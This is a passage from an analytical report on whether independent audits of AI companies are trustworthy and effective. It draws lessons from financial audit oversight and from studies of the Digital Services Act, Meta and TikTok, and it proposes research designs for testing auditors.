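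Accreditation keeps out firms that cannot do the work, but it is weak evidence that a particular audit was good. Albert notes that the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. The case did not involve X or the DSA, but BDO is the kind of large, established firm that would pass an accreditation test.

Inspecting audit files is a more direct check on the auditor's work. An inspector picks a finished audit, reads the working papers and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For Model B, the papers should show which models the auditor sampled, who supplied the dates and how the auditor confirmed them. An inspector would quickly spot an auditor who had accepted the company's word. A carefully invented log might still pass inspection, so some checks should repeat the measurement, as the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat did.

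Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors set up accounts that behave like children and adults, then compare the adverts each account receives. A regulator could check the auditors' conclusions by running the same experiment on a few platforms each year.

Legal liability is harder to get right. The threat of a lawsuit gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but it may also lead the auditor to give no opinion at all. Albert thinks the auditors refused to judge matters under investigation because they feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. If a wrong opinion can cost an auditor $20 million and there is no penalty for withholding one, the auditor will leave out the hardest questions.

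A better rule would penalise auditors for inventing evidence, hiding conflicts of interest or skipping work they said they had done. It would protect auditors whose honest judgements a court or regulator later rejects. It would also limit when an auditor may decline to give an opinion, and require any auditor that did so to publish the evidence it had gathered on the question.

### What the American audit board achieved

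The best-studied overseer of auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* explains that the auditing profession had regulated itself for more than 50 years before that. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects finished audits and punishes firms that break the rules.

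Under self-regulation, accounting firms reviewed one another. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared these peer reviews and the PCAOB's own inspection reports with signs of poor auditing, such as whether companies later had to correct their accounts. The PCAOB's reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones, but the study found no evidence that the peer reviews did. This is a warning for AI auditing, where the few qualified organisations know each other well and might find it natural to review each other's work.

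It is harder to show that inspections made audits better. The profession has harshly criticised the programme as ineffective, and Defond and Lennox acknowledged in 2017 that earlier research had generally found little evidence of improvement in American audits. Their study, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017), examined audits of companies' internal controls, the closest financial equivalent to what an Illinois auditor will examine. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm responded by giving clients unfavourable opinions more often.

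The study compared audit firms with different inspection results over several years, so a general trend is less likely to explain the increase in unfavourable opinions. But the increase is an improvement only if the clients deserved those opinions, and a nervous auditor could fail companies whose controls were good.

Daniel Aobdia's research, described in Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, suggests that inspections also affect audits that inspectors don't read. After a serious finding, auditors spent more hours on other clients handled by the same office or partner. After a clean inspection, audit quality fell the next year, and hours fell the year after that. Aobdia suggests that auditors relaxed because inspectors were less likely to choose the same client again soon. An AI oversight board could give auditors less reason to relax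 by picking some files at random every year, whatever it found the year before.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) compared companies that public oversight of auditors reached at different times. It found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once oversight of its auditor had begun. This is good evidence that investors believed the accounts more, but weaker evidence that the accounts had become more accurate.

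In August 2026, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, reported in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the share of the board's inspected audits with deficiencies was still falling. That figure does not describe audits in general because inspectors deliberately choose risky ones, as NACD, an association of company directors, explains. Suppose they inspect the ten riskiest of 100 audits and find faults in four. The published deficiency rate is 40%, but if only 5% of the other 90 are faulty, the true rate for all 100 is 8.5%. A change in which audits the inspectors choose could therefore change the published rate even if auditors did nothing differently.

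The evidence supports public inspection of AI auditors better than it supports self-regulation. With perhaps six large developers to audit, an inspection board could read every audit file instead of a sample. But it would need scarce experts, and it would have to define a competent frontier audit before it could fault anyone for falling short. It would also learn about its mistakes more slowly than the PCAOB, because false accounts often come to light when a company runs out of money, while a missed danger in an AI model may stay hidden for years. Inspection could also reduce competition in AI auditing, which already has few firms. Some small accounting firms left the market when the PCAOB was created, and studies disagree about whether that was good for audit quality.

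### Audit-washing

Critics of weak audits worry about audit-washing, in which an audit lends a company credibility it has not earned. They argue that most people can't see the evidence, so they rely on the auditor's verdict. Because a weak auditor passes nearly every company, the public then trusts a dangerous one more than it would have without an audit.

Suppose 30 of 100 developers are breaking a safety rule. A strict auditor passes the 70 compliant developers and wrongly passes six of the other 30, so about 8% of the 76 that pass are breaking the rule. A weak auditor passes the same 70 and 27 of the 30, so about 28% of those that pass are breaking it, barely below the 30% among all developers. The weak auditor's passes do harm when readers assume that only 8% of the developers that received them are breaking the rule.

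DSA auditors gave most services a negative opinion overall, but they failed services more often on the easier questions. In 2025, they failed 43% of services over notices to people who had reported content. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, they failed 9% and reached no conclusion for 17%. A platform could therefore earn a better opinion by fixing its notices without becoming any less dangerous to children or elections.

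Defenders can also say that even a timid audit brings out facts. Holznagel criticizes the DSA reports harshly but still found some of their contents useful. Readers learned, for instance, that Facebook suspends people for "frequently" posting plainly illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for 24 hours. Outsiders needed to know that threshold before they could debate it.

The best reply is that publication lets outsiders check the audits. Holznagel, Albert, and Solarova and colleagues could criticise the DSA reports because the law made companies publish them. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) use the same first rounds of audits to argue for better rules on sampling content, and note that "auditing the auditors" is still necessary. This reply is much weaker for the White House accord, which does not require the companies to publish anything.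 If a company announces only that an independent auditor has approved its controls, readers cannot tell how strict the audit was.

Cooley tells developers that an independent audit can reduce the risk of regulatory inquiries and increase the confidence of customers and investors. If regulators do leave audited companies alone, a weak audit protects a careless developer from scrutiny as well as giving it good publicity. Regulators could prevent this by running their own checks on randomly chosen companies each year, including companies that had just passed an audit.

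## What research has measured and what is missing

Most research on AI auditing either proposes ways to audit or tests AI systems from outside. Very little of it measures whether auditors' reports are true, and even less measures whether audits change what companies do.

### What researchers have counted

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022. An earlier review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), had covered 62. Birhane and colleagues counted any evaluation that was independent of the engineering team and meant to hold someone to account, so their collection includes much more than third-party audits. Most of the audits tested a particular product, model or algorithm. Others examined training data or the institutions around a system, and some papers discussed auditing itself.

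Newer reviews find many proposals. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. About two-thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed the recent growth in frontier auditing. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) looked for empirical studies of how auditors check whether systems hold up under difficult conditions. Its two reviewers read 606 papers in full and scored 88 for quality.

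*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 AI audit tools, from checklists to software. Nearly half help auditors set or manage standards, and about three in ten measure a system's performance. Fewer than 15 tools help people press for change after an audit, and only two help auditors communicate their results. These counts don't show how well the tools work. The paper also cites a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit, so two auditors could examine the same company in quite different ways.

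Compliance studies, such as the null compliance study in New York, measure how many companies publish an audit. Interviews show what practitioners think goes wrong. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners, one of whom complained that companies tend to admit only auditors who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. If that is common, researchers who study the audits that companies allow will see an unusually favorable sample.

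### Whether audits have changed conduct

Birhane and colleagues also looked for the consequences of audits done outside universities. Journalists had the clearest successes. For example, their investigations helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. The effects of audits by the three consulting firms in the review, which work for paying clients, were mostly unclear. Of the auditors in the review, these firms most resemble the ones that Illinois and the White House accord rely on.

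This comparison probably makes paid audits look worse than they are, because a newspaper announces its successes, while a consultant's client may fix a fault without announcing it. The review also had no comparison group and counted even media coverage as an impact.

An audit's effect is hard to isolate when a company also faces other pressures. HireVue said it would stop using facial analysis after ORCAA audited its hiring tools. By then, a campaign group had also filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, which may have mattered more than the audit.

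Face-analysis software provides somewhat better evidence. Amazon and Microsoft released updated products after public audits of how accurately their software classified people's gender. *Saving Face* (2020) found that both companies' products had smaller gaps between demographic groups on that task than on the others tested. The companies may have made real improvements, but only on the task the auditors had checked. The audits were not randomly assigned, so other causes remain possible.

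Evidence from outside AI is also mixed. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which publishing food inspection results made businesses comply more, and others that found similar schemes ineffective.

### Two outside tests of companies under review

The nearest thing to a check on an AI auditor comes from Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over allegations that it delivered housing adverts in a discriminatory way. Meta agreed to make the audience for these adverts match, by race and sex, the pool of people who could have seen them. The gap between the two is the share of views that would have to move between groups to produce a match. For race, the gap must be no more than 10% in 81% of adverts with at least 1,000 views.

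An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the department's consent. Every four months Meta sends Guidehouse totals for each advert, and Guidehouse recalculates the gaps. It has few ways to check whether the totals are right.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying adverts and running each one twice, once with a housing label that switched the system on and once without. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This supports Meta on the point that Guidehouse checks. However, the researchers had to estimate the make-up of the pool from the audiences they got with the system on, so the agreement may be somewhat weaker than it looks.

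They also found that, across all 36 pairs, the adverts reached about 10% fewer people on average with the system on, and each person cost about 12% more to reach. Recalculating the gaps could not reveal this, because the settlement counts views instead of people. Showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. An honest reviewer who calculated everything correctly could therefore pass a system that showed the adverts to fewer people.

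Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where the settlement set no target. When Imana and colleagues applied the job and credit labels to a hair-product advert, the gap stayed above 10%, similar to the gap with the system off. This suggests that Meta did more where a binding target applied. But the test used a single advert with three audiences and can't separate the reviewer's effect from the settlement's.

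A test of TikTok found a similar gap between a rule and its aim. The EU's Digital Services Act bans adverts that target minors using profiles of their interests. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of accounts, each with a simulated minor and an adult who had the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. The formal adverts shown to minors complied with the ban, but other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, closely matched the minors' interests. The law's definition of an advert excludes these videos.

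The TikTok study does not directly test TikTok's auditors either, because KPMG's first audit covered an earlier period than the study and gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors. In New York, the Comptroller rechecked the city's reviews of published audits but did not independently measure how the hiring tools treated applicants.

No published study appears to have compared a paid auditor's conclusion about an AI system with an independent measurement of the same system over the same period. It also appears that no one has audited a random selection of AI companies and compared their later conduct with that of the rest.

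### The evidence for each condition

The table sorts the main evidence for the six conditions by how researchers obtained it. The last column lists claims that so far have only arguments to support them.

| Condition | Experiment | Observation | Argument only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion captures the aim | Paired adverts on Meta; paired accounts on TikTok | Scores of developers' safety frameworks | Stricter criteria would make a catastrophe less likely |
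| The duty reaches the right companies | None | Counts of published audits in New York City | Registers or declarations would find the missing employers |
| The auditor reports truthfully | Gujarat's factories | Car inspections in Chile; gaps in DSA audit reports | Gujarat's reforms would work for frontier AI |
| The auditor can see the evidence | None on real audits | METR's three visits to OpenAI | Each higher assurance level would catch more breaches |
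| What the auditor examined matches what is in use | Tests that detect substituted models | On-road car tests; a fairness audit repeated after a year | Reviews triggered by updates would keep certificates accurate |
| A finding changes conduct | Gujarat's factories | Face-analysis products after public audits; platforms' replies to DSA audits | Paid audits would make frontier developers safer |

The AI experiments in this table tested systems, not auditors. Only the third and sixth conditions have support from a randomised trial of auditing, and both rely on the same trial of factory audits. That trial is good evidence that auditors' incentives affect their honesty, but weaker evidence about AI companies, because a developer may respond to a bad report differently from a factory.

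### Why direct tests are difficult

To check whether an audit was right, a researcher needs a better measure of the truth than the audit used, and experts may disagree about what that measure is. Vadlamani and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica criticised it for wrongly flagging more Black defendants than white defendants, and the developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

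Both claims can be true. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool labels 600 of 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants high-risk. In each group, 60% of those labelled high-risk and 20% of the others reoffend, so the labels predict reoffending equally well for both groups. But 240 of the 560 Black defendants who do not reoffend are labelled high-risk, or 43%, compared with 80 of 720 white defendants, or 11%. An auditor could pass or fail the tool on the same data, and further measurement would not show which verdict was correct unless someone first chose a criterion.

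Secrecy also makes audits harder to study. When Solarova and colleagues compared four DSA audit reports, they could study only what the auditors reported doing, and they thought confidentiality agreements might rule out interviews. Verma and colleagues write that AI developers often regard documentation as optional, so some of the records researchers need may not exist.

The small number of frontier developers is harder to overcome. Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in false reports by AI auditors as large as the one in Gujarat, from 29% to about 6%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real (the study's power), and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not (the significance level). The standard formula for the number of audits in each group is

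n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of false reports, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2059 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0529 ≈ 39.

The study would need 78 separate audits in total. That is feasible among employers, though many share an audit through their vendor. To detect a smaller effect, such as a fall from 10% to 2%, researchers would need about 135 audits per group.

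With six frontier developers, researchers could put three in each group. The most extreme result would be that all three auditors in one group filed false reports and none in the other did. A split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten, so no result could meet the 5% standard for statistical significance.

Checking more findings at each developer adds less information when errors at the same company are correlated. If researchers check ten findings at each of the six developers and that correlation is 0.5, the 60 findings provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

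### Designs that could work

A regulator could measure the effect of audits by staggering when they become mandatory. For example, a city might randomly assign 300 employers to have their first audit in January, in July or the following January. Independent testers would evaluate all 300 employers' hiring tools every six months, and the employers still waiting for their first audit would serve as the comparison group.

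The testers would have to measure conduct directly, because reported violations can be misleading. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied a programme for facilities that discharge pollution. They compared changes over time in facilities affected by the programme with changes elsewhere. Discharges fell, but reported violations rose and reporting became more complete. Violation counts alone would have suggested that the programme made things worse.

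Staggering audit start dates works better for studying deployers than frontier developers. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on the same day for all existing large developers, and the White House pledge gives all six companies the same deadline for hiring an auditor. Comparing Illinois with another state would not help much, because the same companies sell the same models in both.

Duplicate audits can produce useful evidence from a single developer. Two teams would examine the same company over the same period without sharing their work. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, the total would be

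12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 different problems, so both probably missed about four others. If both teams relied on the same incomplete log, the number missed would be higher. Duplicate audits also show how often competent auditors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, which would help regulators decide how precise a criterion needs to be.

Another approach is to plant defects. With the developer's consent, an independent organiser could put 20 false dates into copies of the developer's test records and count how many the auditor finds. The organiser would record each change and reverse it afterwards. If the auditor finds 14, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 88%.

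Researchers can measure auditors' performance in controlled experiments. In one, reported in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors looked for failures in generative AI, with and without help from an AI assistant. With help, they made an AI system fail more than three times as often, but the average number of different types of failure they found rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which could easily be chance. A trial with planted defects should therefore include many types of defect, because otherwise an auditor who is good at finding one type could score misleadingly high.

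Tests that plant defects for auditors to find mainly measure skill. An auditor that knows it is being tested has little reason to hide what it finds, so its score is weak evidence of whether it would report a real breach when doing so might mean losing a client.

Back-checks of factual findings, such as whether the developer tested a model before its staff used it, measure honesty better. They need no comparison group because the aim is to estimate how often reports are wrong. If a second team rechecked 60 independent findings and found no errors, the error rate for such findings would probably be below 5%. The estimate would be less certain if errors clustered at one company or auditor.

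These studies need funding and access to audit reports. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. Money from AI companies would create the same conflict of interest as it does in auditing, so a pooled fund or public grant would be safer. Lawmakers could also let approved researchers read the unredacted reports under the same confidentiality rules as the auditors.

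To learn whether the Illinois audits change developers' conduct, researchers need to measure that conduct before January 2028, for example by recording how often developers finish their promised safety tests before staff start using a model. Even that baseline may come too late to show how developers behaved without auditors, because the White House pledge should bring auditors into the six companies first.
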